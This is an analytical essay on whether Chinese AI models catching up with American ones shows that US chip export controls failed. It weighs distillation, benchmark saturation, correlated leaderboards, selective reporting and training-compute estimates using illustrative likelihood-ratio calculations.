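Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and has worked on the open American model Olmo 3, accepts that the distillation campaigns happened but doubts they mattered so much. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he calls DeepSeek's share negligible for training a model. He estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, compared with 20 billion in a similar dataset for Olmo 3. That is enough to improve a model noticeably, but he doesn't consider it crucial. Lambert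 has a stake too, since Olmo's developers rely on model-written training data.

Lambert's main reason, given in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, is that copying a stronger model matters less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of the final result. Early in post-training, a model learns by imitating worked answers, which a stronger model such as Claude can write. This helps most when a lab enters a field that is new to it, such as research-level physics. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model learns from the scores on its own attempts, so Claude's attempts can't replace them. Lambert adds that Anthropic's Fable 5 probably came out too late to help train Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

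The companies named in the dispute support him to some extent. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* names Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as challengers to the American leaders. Anthropic didn't name Z.ai or Alibaba in February, and MiniMax, which had by far the most traffic of the three laboratories it did name, isn't one of the article's four. However, Anthropic can only see its own service, and a laboratory could have copied from other American models or escaped detection.

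The accusations grew on 8 September 2026, when the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from some of the most advanced American models in "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities". Beijing rejected the claims as unfounded, called distillation common practice and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society said the allegations were still contested.

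Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot that month of passing some of their own users' requests to Claude. If a company did that, a benchmark run through its online service might partly measure Claude, which couldn't happen in a test on downloaded parameters, like CAISI's of GLM-5.2.

Chan told Congress that the campaigns were serious but couldn't fully explain the progress of Chinese laboratories, which publish real innovations that American researchers recognise. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories without a large technology company's data. On the present evidence, American models probably sped up some Chinese laboratories, but it would be a stretch to say the convergence depended on those models.

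Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because extraction at scale needs advanced chips. This is only partly convincing, because chips in American data centres generate the copied answers and learning from them takes little compute. In the earlier example, 10,000 H100s took 17 days to train a model on 10 trillion tokens. Lambert's upper estimate of 400 billion tokens is 4% of that, or about 16 hours on the same chips. Chips matter far more for the reinforcement learning that follows. Lambert describes distillation as a way for laboratories that can't buy enough chips to get more compute, which makes it a way around the controls, much like renting chips.

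### What the follower reading needs

The follower reading needs three assumptions:

- The frontier keeps demanding more compute.
- Matching an older result keeps getting cheaper for followers.
- Chips rather than money set the limit for Chinese developers.

**Growing demand for compute.** The evidence for this up to 2025 is strong. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models has grown four to five times a year since 2010. If the trends in their supercomputer data hold, the leading machine in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial site uses. They expect power to be the main obstacle. If a power shortage slowed the largest American training runs, Chinese developers could catch up even on expensive tasks while the effect of the controls stayed the same.

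GLM-5.3 complicates this assumption but doesn't refute it. It has about 750 billion parameters, a third as many as Kimi K3, yet Interconnects reports that it beat K3 on many benchmarks. Z.ai used more compute on post-training, so the example shows that a model's size is a poor guide to the compute used to develop it.

Hardly anyone disputes that **costs fall for laboratories that follow the leaders**, but people disagree about where the savings come from. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that laboratories with little compute are unlikely to find new methods faster than those with more. Modern language models, scaling laws (the rules that predict how models improve with size) and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google, so the natural route for a laboratory with less compute is to copy what they found.

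Chan gives examples to the contrary. DeepSeek devised a form of attention, the operation that relates the words in a text to one another, that needs less computation, and Z.ai and others adopted it. Moonshot built a version of one model that stores each parameter in four bits, so it needs far fewer computing resources to run. Chinese laboratories evidently produce some of the efficiency gains themselves and share them with one another.

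**Chinese laboratories are short of chips rather than money.** This assumption separates the follower reading from the ordinary-follower claim, and it is the weakest of the three. Lambert supports it, describing Chinese laboratories as having "more funding than they can spend on research compute". ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also placed large orders for Nvidia's cut-down chips, which suggests that they had money to spend.

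Chan thinks both limits apply, especially to start-ups. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Like McGuire's spending ratio, these figures don't show which limit came first. A start-up's finances can also change quickly. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and was reportedly running at $1 billion a year by August 2026. If its models stayed just as far behind on expensive tasks while its revenue grew nearly tenfold, a lack of money would become a less convincing explanation.

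The follower reading assumes a chip shortage caused by Washington, so proving that a shortage exists wouldn't be enough to support it. For part of 2026, Beijing was holding back H200s that Washington had agreed to license.

### Rescuing a reading after the result

If the measured gap shrinks again next year, a supporter of the controls can blame leaked dies, stockpiled memory, distillation, overfitted benchmarks or the slowness of export rules. If it widens, a critic can say that Beijing withheld the H200s, that Chinese companies turned to cheap products or that American companies released their models sooner. Most of these explanations contain some truth, but someone who picks one after seeing the result can defend either reading whatever happens to the gap.

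Philosophers have had trouble saying when it is reasonable to save a theory by blaming an auxiliary assumption. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, held that scientists protect the core of a theory this way. Mayo (1996) points out in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* that he conceded they could defend any core theory like this and still meet his own standard for progress. Gershman (2019) notes that psychologists tend to treat such rescues as a flaw in human reasoning, but banning them would be worse, since one led to the discovery of Neptune.

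A workable test is whether the person stated the assumption before the result. If not, there should be a way to check it without using the benchmark score it is supposed to explain, and the check must be able to show that the assumption is false. Adams and Leverrier proposed their planet after Uranus had departed from its predicted orbit, which was legitimate because an astronomer could point a telescope at the predicted place and find no planet there. In the bread example, you can check the yeast packet after the loaf has failed, provided that you are prepared to find that the yeast hasn't expired. The factor also has to be large enough to explain the result.

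The evidence for the TSMC leak doesn't depend on benchmarks. Engineers took the chips apart and found that dies made officially for the Chinese company Sophgo matched those in Huawei's processors. Heim wrote about the leak more than a year before Kimi K3. TSMC has since stopped shipping to Sophgo, so supporters of the controls who use the leak to explain a strong Chinese model should also say when the stock will run out. If Chinese models are still close to the frontier after that date, they should treat it as evidence against their view.

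The evidence supports distillation as an explanation for only some laboratories' results. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so the explanation came before the result. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are too few to explain much. If nobody had accused a laboratory of distillation when it released its model, distillation is a guess until someone finds separate evidence.

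The argument that the controls need more time can be tested only if it gives a date. Harithas does this by estimating that the strain will show around 2030, when a single model takes millions of chips. Heim's version, that the controls may eventually have more effect as training clusters grow, can't be proven wrong as stated because it doesn't say when.

The critics' best defense is Beijing's restriction on Nvidia chips. Graylin mentioned it in the spring of 2026, before the summer's results, and the report of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong is separate evidence for it. But any critic who uses this defense, including Graylin, concedes that a shortage of chips slows Chinese laboratories.

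Critics can also account for distillation by saying that the controls fail because Chinese companies can learn from American models. That may well be true, but it is a narrower claim than their original one. It implies that chip controls might work if American companies stopped the copying, whereas the original claim implies that the controls would make little difference even then.

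## Calculate the likelihood ratio of a convergence result

Any assumption about a benchmark may be true or false, and a claim about the chip controls usually predicts something different in each case. The probability of a result under a claim is therefore a weighted average over the cases:

P(result | claim) = Σ P(result | claim, assumption) × P(assumption | claim)

The Σ means you add up the cases, here the one where the assumption is true and the one where it is false. Dividing the total for one claim by the total for its rival gives the likelihood ratio. You multiply the prior odds between the two claims by this ratio to get the odds given the result.

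### The sum for one benchmark

Suppose the gap between the best American and the best Chinese model has narrowed on some benchmark. The main assumption to settle is whether that benchmark was near saturation. The probabilities below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and readers can substitute their own.

Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the benchmark was near saturation. If it was, scores would bunch together at the top whether or not the controls work, so narrowing has a probability of 0.95 under both readings. The probability is slightly below 1 because scores are noisy.

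If the benchmark wasn't near saturation, Chinese models must really have gained ground. Under the failure reading, this is fairly likely, say 0.8, because the controls hardly slow Chinese developers, though American companies could still pull ahead by spending more. Under the follower reading, the probability is perhaps 0.6, because older results take less and less compute to match, but the chip shortage still slows Chinese developers.

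| | Near saturation | Not near saturation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure reading | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Follower reading | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.81 |

The likelihood ratio is 0.89 / 0.81, or 1.1 in favour of the failure reading. Someone who started with even odds should now give that reading a 52% probability.

You can often tell from the scores whether the benchmark was saturated. If it was, the two probabilities are equal and the result is no evidence about the controls. If it wasn't, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33, and a 50% prior becomes 57%.

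Other assumptions enter the sum in the same way. The follower reading's 0.6 might be an average over whether large numbers of chips leaked to China. If a leak had a probability of 0.5, and narrowing on an unsaturated benchmark has a probability of 0.8 with a leak and 0.4 without one, the average is 0.6.

Seeing the gap narrow legitimately raises a supporter's probability of a leak from 0.5 to 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. If the supporter instead sets it to 1 after seeing the result and recalculates, the probability of narrowing becomes 0.8 and the likelihood ratio becomes exactly 1, so the result seems not to count against the follower reading. The formula prevents this only if the probability of a leak was set before the result or comes from separate evidence.

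### An upper limit on what narrowing can show

There is a limit on the ratio that doesn't depend on the details of the rival claim. Let p be the probability of narrowing under the follower reading, and let q be its probability under any rival. The ratio in the rival's favour is q / p. No probability exceeds 1, so

q / p ≤ 1 / p

If the follower reading gives narrowing a probability of 0.81, then narrowing can favour a rival reading by a factor of at most 1.23, which would raise the rival's probability from 50% to at most 55%. This limit applies even to a theory that someone invents afterwards to fit the result perfectly. Narrowing counts ten to one against the follower reading only if that reading gave it a probability of 0.1 or less.

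The limit on the ratio depends on how precisely the result is described. "The gap fell from 15% to 3% within a year" is much more precise than "the gap narrowed", and it might have a probability of only 0.05 under the follower reading, which would raise the limit to 20. But those exact figures are also unlikely under the failure reading. If their probability under that reading were 0.08, the ratio would be only 1.6. Because the limit is loose for a precise result, one has to estimate both probabilities.

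The probability that the gap would not narrow is 1 − 0.89 = 0.11 under the failure reading and 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 under the follower reading. The likelihood ratio is 0.58, so seeing no narrowing would lower the probability of the failure reading from 50% to 37%. Narrowing raises it by only about two points.

The difference arises because the two outcomes were not equally probable. Someone with even odds expected narrowing with a probability of 0.85, the average of 0.89 and 0.81. The average of the two possible new opinions, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the old one: 0.85 × 52.4% + 0.15 × 36.7% = 50%. Otherwise you could predict which way your opinion would move, and you should already have changed it. A result that nearly everybody expected can therefore change opinions only slightly.

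### The same sum for the denial claim

The denial claim, that the controls will keep Chinese developers from building any model near the frontier, predicts narrowing less well. A Chinese model well behind the frontier could still catch up on an easy test, so if the claim is true, the probability of narrowing might be 0.6 near saturation and, say, 0.1 on other tests. The total is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40.

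Dividing the failure reading's 0.89 by this figure gives a likelihood ratio of 2.2. Someone who had considered the two claims equally likely should now be 69% confident in the failure reading.

That may explain why people find convergence so persuasive. If you consider only two options, that the controls keep China out or that they don't work, a narrowing gap is fairly good evidence that they don't work. Adding the follower reading as a third option weakens that case. If you start with a one-third probability on each, narrowing raises the failure reading to 42% and the follower reading to 39%, and lowers the denial claim to 19%.

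A ratio of 2.2 is still too small to refute the denial claim. The level Chinese models have reached, such as Kimi K3's third place on a broad index, is stronger evidence against it. A Chinese model can narrow the gap on a single test and still be well behind, because the test may be saturated. On a benchmark that clearly isn't saturated, the ratio against the denial claim rises to 0.8 / 0.1 = 8.

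### What would make the ratio large

| Assumptions | Failure reading | Follower reading | Ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.89 | 0.81 | 1.1 | 52% |
| Saturation has probability 0.9 | 0.935 | 0.915 | 1.02 | 51% |
| Certainly not saturated | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.3 | 57% |
| Saturation 0.6; otherwise, the failure reading guarantees narrowing and the follower reading rules it out | 0.97 | 0.57 | 1.7 | 63% |
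| Certainly not saturated, follower reading gives 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.7 | 73% |
| Certainly not saturated, follower reading gives 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 10 | 91% |

The fourth row uses the most extreme values possible for an unsaturated benchmark, and the ratio still reaches only 1.7. As long as there is a 0.6 probability that the benchmark was saturated, no assumption about how much chips matter can make the result strong evidence. A large ratio requires a benchmark with plenty of room for higher scores and a follower reading that makes narrowing improbable.

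Measuring the gap in months of lag removes most of the saturation problem, because the lag doesn't shrink merely when scores approach a ceiling. A shrinking lag is also harder to explain under the follower reading, since falling costs let a follower reach last year's level but don't by themselves make it get there sooner each year. One might reasonably lower the follower reading's probability of a shrinking lag to 0.5, for a ratio of 1.6. Lag in months seems a fairer test than a percentage gap on one benchmark, but it still leaves most of the question unanswered.

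### Ten leaderboards

Likelihood ratios from several leaderboards can be multiplied only if the results are independent under each claim. This means that once you assume the failure reading (or the follower reading) is true, knowing some of the results doesn't help you predict the others. If ten leaderboards all showed the gap narrowing and met this condition, their ten ratios of 1.1 would multiply to 2.6, which takes even odds to 72%.

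The leaderboards aren't independent, because the same few models appear on all of them. When a Chinese company releases a strong model, the gap tends to shrink on most of them within days. The factor for the second leaderboard is therefore the probability that its gap narrows given that the first did, under the failure reading, divided by the same probability under the follower reading. Suppose that once the gap has narrowed on one leaderboard, the probability that it narrows on all nine others is 0.90 under the failure reading and 0.85 under the follower reading. Together, the nine then multiply the ratio by 1.06, bringing it to about 1.16.

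Epoch AI ranked models on different benchmarks and compared the rankings. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, as between benchmarks of the same kind.

For n results that all have the same correlation r with one another, a standard formula gives the number of independent results they are worth:

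n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With n = 10 and r = 0.73, the ten leaderboards are equivalent to 10 / 7.57, or 1.3, independent ones. This probably exaggerates the overlap, because Epoch's comparison includes models released years apart. A 2025 model beats a 2019 model on almost any test, which pushes up the correlation. But even at r = 0.4, the ten leaderboards are equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones.

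These figures describe agreement about which models are better, but the calculation needs the correlation between changes in the US–China gap, which could differ. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) show how misleading it can be to use one correlation in place of another. They compared five variants of the same Qwen model on two tests. Across the individual questions from both tests, the variants' results had a correlation of about 0.90. For the average of the two test scores, which would have determined the variants' ranking, the correlation was only 0.46. The smaller test had about 9% of the questions but caused about 91% of the random variation in the average.

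Other studies also find that one common factor explains much of the variation in models' scores, but they disagree about how much. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes about half of the variation to this factor, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% across 156 models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) attributes 90%, but across only 19 models and five benchmarks.

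Epoch's post suggests two explanations for the correlation between benchmark scores. Models may have a single underlying ability that raises all their scores at once, in which case a tenth benchmark adds almost no evidence to the first. Or developers may work separately on each ability because customers want all of them. Narrowing on ten benchmarks would then mean that Chinese companies had paid for ten separate improvements, and the tenth would be a little more evidence of how many resources they have. Epoch leans slightly towards the second explanation, because Claude models are unusually good at agentic tasks and weaker at mathematics. If that explanation is right, it matters which benchmarks the gap narrowed on, especially the expensive ones.

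More leaderboards help establish whether Chinese models caught up, but not why. Even if a thousand leaderboards proved beyond doubt that they had, the likelihood ratio would be 1.33, because the probability of catching up is 0.8 under the failure reading and 0.6 under the follower reading. More results could not raise it to the false product of 2.6.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* sensibly reports a single lag of about six and a half months from dozens of tests, so the likelihood ratio only has to be calculated once.

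### Selective reporting

News coverage makes the overlap worse because several articles often report the same measurement. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported in July that the gap had been 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported 3% in October. Both took their numbers from Bloomberg Intelligence and cited the same analyst, Robert Lea, so these two articles and Mint's all report the same series.

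The size of the narrowing also depends on the starting point. The October article measured the fall from 15% earlier in the year, but according to the July article, the gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. A fall to 3% divides the gap by five if it started at 15%, and by a little over three if it started at 10%.

The starting point matters even more for the Stanford figure that the China Daily article also quotes. In March 2026 the American lead on Arena was smaller than in 2023 but larger than in February 2025.

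If reporters tend to pick out leaderboards where the gap narrowed, the number of reports is weak evidence about whether the controls work. Suppose there are 20 leaderboards, generously treated as independent, and the gap on each narrows with probability 0.89 under the failure reading and 0.81 under the follower reading. Under either reading, the gap narrows on at least ten of them with probability above 99.9%, so a newspaper that wants ten examples can nearly always find them. The likelihood ratio for finding ten examples is therefore about 1.

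The full count can even point the other way. Suppose 16 of the 20 narrowed and four didn't. The ratio is

(0.89 / 0.81)¹⁶ × (0.11 / 0.19)⁴ = 4.5 × 0.11 = 0.5

That favours the follower reading by two to one, because 16 out of 20 is about what it predicted, and the failure reading expected closer to 18. With these numbers each leaderboard that fails to narrow cancels almost six that do. A reader who hears about ten of the 16 and none of the four would calculate 2.6 in favour of the failure reading. (Since real leaderboards aren't independent, neither 2.6 nor 0.5 is a sound estimate, but the direction of the error is the same.)

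Qian gives an example of the same habit in the debate over AI talent. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, Qian reports, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Stories about prominent researchers who returned to China from the United States, such as Moonshot AI's chief executive, suggest that American laboratories are losing their talent, but you need the whole group of 100 to know how typical those researchers are.

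Developers also choose which scores to publish. Yang and Chen cite evidence that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before releasing the best one. The highest of many scores is partly luck. If 27 equally good variants had independent random errors, the highest score would be, on average, about two standard errors above the true level. Variants of one model tend to err on the same questions, so the real effect is smaller. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 such variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are.

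They also checked 394 claims on another public leaderboard that one model was better than the model ranked just below it. Only three passed an ordinary statistical test, even before accounting for hidden tries. A one-place rise by a Chinese model therefore often isn't a measurable change.

At least one of these distortions probably made Chinese models look worse. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Arena collected far more user data for companies that keep their models closed. Models with public parameters sometimes received less than half as much. Most leading Chinese models have public parameters, so this difference probably helped American companies and hid some of the narrowing between January 2024 and March 2025, the period the study covers.

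There is also some evidence that developers' choices don't matter much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Epoch, 2025) compared nine benchmarks on which leading laboratories had published scores with ten on which they hadn't. If laboratories were training for the first nine or publishing only flattering results, their models should do unusually well on them. Epoch found no statistically significant sign of this. With so few benchmarks, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed, and the comparison doesn't address what journalists choose to report.

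### Whether the follower reading expected convergence

The calculation depends on p, and critics can fairly suspect that supporters of the controls raised it after seeing the results. The best answer is a dated prediction. Heim, who supported the controls, forecast in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* on 29 April 2025 that China would "likely" match American models that year. He also warned policymakers against "overreacting to predictable Chinese advancements".

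If "likely" means 55% to 80%, as it does in American intelligence reports, Heim's forecast implies that his p was at least 0.55, because Chinese models can't match American ones without the gap narrowing. The likelihood ratio against his version of the follower reading is therefore at most 1 / 0.55 = 1.8.

One forecaster proves little about what other supporters of the controls expected. The other evidence is mixed:

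- Heim told ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that the gap had been narrowing slightly, but that is the same forecaster again and doesn't count as independent support.
- Recorded Future (2025), a security company, wrote in May 2025 that the lag was shortening. It was describing a trend, and an observer can do that without holding any view about the controls.
- Barath Harithas of CSIS expected China to be able to match the largest American clusters for some years. That is a second forecast of the right kind, from someone who also supports the controls.
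- The AI Futures Project, which thinks the controls raise Chinese companies' costs, expected the gap to stay the same size. It was writing about compute rather than benchmark scores, but someone who applied that forecast to models would give narrowing a lower p.
- Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes the closeness of Chinese models to talent, loopholes and distillation. It offers this as an explanation of a result it already knew, so it can't help to fix p.

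The number of supporters matters less than it might seem, because the probability p depends on a claim and its assumptions. A dated forecast shows that someone could derive a high p from them without hindsight. A supporter who had expected the gap to stay wide would hold a different version of the follower reading, with a p of perhaps 0.3 on unsaturated benchmarks. That version should now lose more credibility. With the other numbers unchanged, the likelihood ratio against it is 0.89 / 0.69 = 1.3, or 2.7 if the benchmark certainly wasn't saturated.

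A more serious objection is that Heim already knew about most of the convergence on Arena when he made his forecast. He wrote three months after DeepSeek released R1, and the American lead had almost vanished by February 2025. His forecast is therefore evidence about p only for what happened after April 2025.

The relevant expectations for the earlier narrowing date from 2022, when CSIS's government sources thought the first rule would leave Chinese customers with a chip from 2017. People who believed that presumably expected Chinese models to fall further behind, but sales of the A800 and H800 soon showed that the hardware prediction was wrong. Narrowing up to early 2025 is therefore moderately strong evidence against what the officials first hoped for, and much weaker evidence against the claim that the controls, as they worked in practice, slowed China somewhat.

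### Diagnosticity and straws in the wind

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, calls evidence diagnostic if it changes how likely the hypotheses are relative to one another. For example, a high temperature shows that a patient is ill, but it gives a doctor little help in choosing among illnesses because many of them cause a fever.

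In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer recommends drawing a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then working along each row to judge one piece of evidence against every hypothesis. He thought people naturally work down the columns instead. They collect everything consistent with the hypothesis they already favour and stop there, without noticing that most of it fits the rival hypotheses too. The cells usually hold plus and minus signs, but Heuer suggests that analysts can replace these with numbers by asking how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. The probabilities of 0.89, 0.81 and 0.40 are one row of such a table.

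His first step is to list all the reasonable hypotheses, which people who argue about the controls often skip. The table should include the ordinary-follower claim, that Chinese developers trail for lack of money or a late start. It predicts the same scores as the follower reading, so narrowing has a probability of 0.81 under both. The likelihood ratio between the two claims is therefore exactly 1, and convergence of any size can't help distinguish them.

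Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) makes a similar distinction between certain and unique predictions. A prediction is certain if its failure would refute the theory, so P(result | claim) is close to 1. It is unique if no other known theory makes it, so P(result | rival) is close to 0. A smoking gun in a suspect's hand is nearly unique evidence of guilt, because innocent people are rarely found holding one. A "hoop test" is certain but not unique. For example, the murderer must have been in the state on the day of the murder, but so were many innocent people.

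Suppose that nine innocent residents out of ten were in the state that day. Learning that the accused was there multiplies the odds of guilt by 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, the same as the ratio for convergence. Learning that the accused was elsewhere would rule out guilt, while a gap that failed to narrow would only multiply the odds that the controls failed by 0.58. Checking whether the gap narrowed is therefore what Van Evera calls a "straw in the wind" test, whose result is indecisive either way. He adds that, unfortunately, most predictions researchers work with are of this type.

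The category a piece of evidence falls into depends on the rival hypothesis. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) sets out Van Evera's four types in a table but warns against taking them rigidly, because prior knowledge and the exact wording of a hypothesis can move the same evidence from one type to another. Narrowing on an unsaturated benchmark has a likelihood ratio of 1.3 between the failure and follower readings, which makes it a straw in the wind. Against the denial claim, the ratio is 8, which makes it much closer to a smoking gun.

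Van Evera also warns against selecting evidence that supports one's hypothesis over evidence that doesn't, which he says older work on international relations often did by "arguing by example". For convergence, this means choosing the benchmarks and the starting date before looking at the scores, then counting the benchmarks where the gap didn't narrow. Heuer would also delete from the table any evidence that doesn't help to choose between hypotheses, and keep a separate list of what he removed. A ratio of 1.1 helps slightly, but an analyst with limited time would do better to look for a result that one of the readings makes improbable.

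## Find observations on which the readings disagree

A narrowing gap is compatible with the failure reading, the follower reading and the ordinary-follower claim, so it does little to distinguish them. Observations that are likely under one and unlikely under another are more useful. The table lists five candidates, with rough, illustrative probabilities under each claim.

| Observation | Failure reading | Follower reading | Ordinary-follower claim | Ratio, follower to failure | Ratio, follower to ordinary-follower |
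|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models trail for longer on expensive tasks than on cheap ones | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Chinese flagships use a tenth or less of the training compute of the largest American ones | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| At least three Chinese developers are near the frontier | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| A Chinese company rations its service after a successful launch | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
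| Chinese developers complain of too little compute | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

A ratio above 1 favours the follower reading. If all five observations were true and independent, the ratios would multiply to 9 against the failure reading but only to 1.6 against the ordinary-follower claim. Both figures overstate the support for the follower reading, because the observations aren't independent: one chip shortage could cause several of them.

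### The lag on expensive tasks

If a lack of chips holds Chinese developers back, their models should take longer to match American ones on tasks that need a lot of compute. The probability of this longer delay under the follower reading is 0.6 rather than nearly 1, because a task that seems to need a lot of compute may turn out to need little. If the controls make little difference and Chinese developers are catching up across the board, the delay should be about the same on all tasks, so the probability is 0.2, which leaves room for exceptions. Observing the longer delay would therefore multiply the odds of the follower reading by 3, raising its probability from 50% to 75% if the two readings started at even odds.

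So far the pattern seems to hold. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four months on short cyber tasks and almost seven on long ones. Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but scaling01 notes that on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Interconnects put the overall gap at three to five months when K3 came out, so K3 was considerably further behind in mathematics than it was overall.

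The main confounder is that Chinese companies may not be trying equally hard on every task. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. Of these, 24 tested vision or agents, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics test among the 35. A company that sells coding agents has little reason to spend compute on research mathematics, so it would trail in that area however many chips it had.

A supporter of the failure reading can also answer this evidence by switching to the ordinary-follower claim, under which the controls still make little difference. If you start with a one-third probability on each claim, observing the longer lag lowers the failure reading to 15% and raises the follower reading to 44% and the ordinary-follower claim to 41%. The probability that the controls matter rises by only 11 points, because the rest of what the failure reading lost went to the ordinary-follower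 claim, which has the same implication for policy.

Comparing Chinese developers with a follower outside China helps a little. The French company Mistral can buy any Nvidia chip, but in May 2025 its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 on ECI, according to Epoch AI, about 12 points behind OpenAI's o3. Alibaba's Qwen3, released eight days earlier, scored 139.4, about 7 points behind o3. Evidently, being free to buy chips isn't enough to put a follower near the frontier. But Alibaba is a far larger company than Mistral, so it might have been even closer to the frontier without the controls.

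### The training compute of flagship models

Epoch AI estimates the number of arithmetic operations in each training run and states how confident it is in each estimate. The table includes the most recent Chinese models that have an estimate.

| Model | Released | Operations | Epoch's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
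| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |

Anyone can check the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The developer's report, *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), gives 49 billion active parameters (the ones the model uses for any one token) and more than 32 trillion tokens of training text. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 6 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰ × 3.2 × 10¹³ = 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, close to Epoch's estimate.

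The American figures are much less certain. If the estimates are right, GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, and Grok 4 used about 120 times as much. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 would have to be 16 times too high for GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking to have used equal compute, which is unlikely but possible for a number labelled speculative. Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out a month apart, but their estimated compute differs by a factor of 7.6, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which American model one picks.

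DeepSeek's training compute grew 2.9 times in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro, or about 2.2 times a year. The long-run trend for notable models is four to five times a year, or about seven times over 16 months. That suggests DeepSeek was falling behind on compute, as the follower reading predicts. There is little 2026 data to compare this with, because Epoch AI has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5. Its April 2026 essay on compute-poor laboratories says the gap in training compute has grown, "though not dramatically so".

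The failure reading has a probability of 0.4 in this row because it has two versions with different predictions. If the chips get through anyway, Chinese training runs should be about as large as American ones, and they don't appear to be. Small runs are what we would expect if better software makes up for having fewer chips. DeepSeek's R1 used about a ninetieth of Grok 3's compute and scored slightly higher on ECI, 139.3 against 138.7. That is good evidence for the software version, though xAI may have used its compute badly.

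The other version remains plausible because of smuggling. Epoch AI's summary page *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute. That is far more than the tens of thousands of chips that Blablová and Rahman reported for 2024, and would put smuggling on a similar scale to the TSMC leak.

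The ordinary-follower claim also predicts small training runs, and the national totals fit it well. According to Epoch AI, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, a ratio of 10 to 1. If chips were much scarcer than money, Chinese compute should be small relative to revenue, but it is slightly large. (The two ratios cover different groups of companies, and Alibaba can pay for AI out of its other businesses, so the comparison is loose.)

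A start-up can also spend more than it earns. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026, when its annual revenue was just over $200 million, according to Fortune (2026). Blablová and Rahman give the H100's original price as $44,000, so half of the $2 billion would buy about 23,000 of them. Running at 40% of their peak speed, those chips could complete a training run of GPT-5's estimated size in about 12 weeks. If Moonshot still trains its flagship models with only about 10²⁵ operations over the next year or two, lack of chips will be a better explanation than lack of money.

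It wouldn't be ruled out, because the final training run is only part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI finds that final runs account for a minority of research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The main confounder is that two companies with equal budgets can have very different final runs if one experiments more. Total compute would be a better measure, and on that measure Anthropic spent over ten times more in 2025 than MiniMax and Z.ai together. Epoch also warns that its coverage of Chinese models may be worse, so it could be missing some large Chinese runs and overstating the gap.

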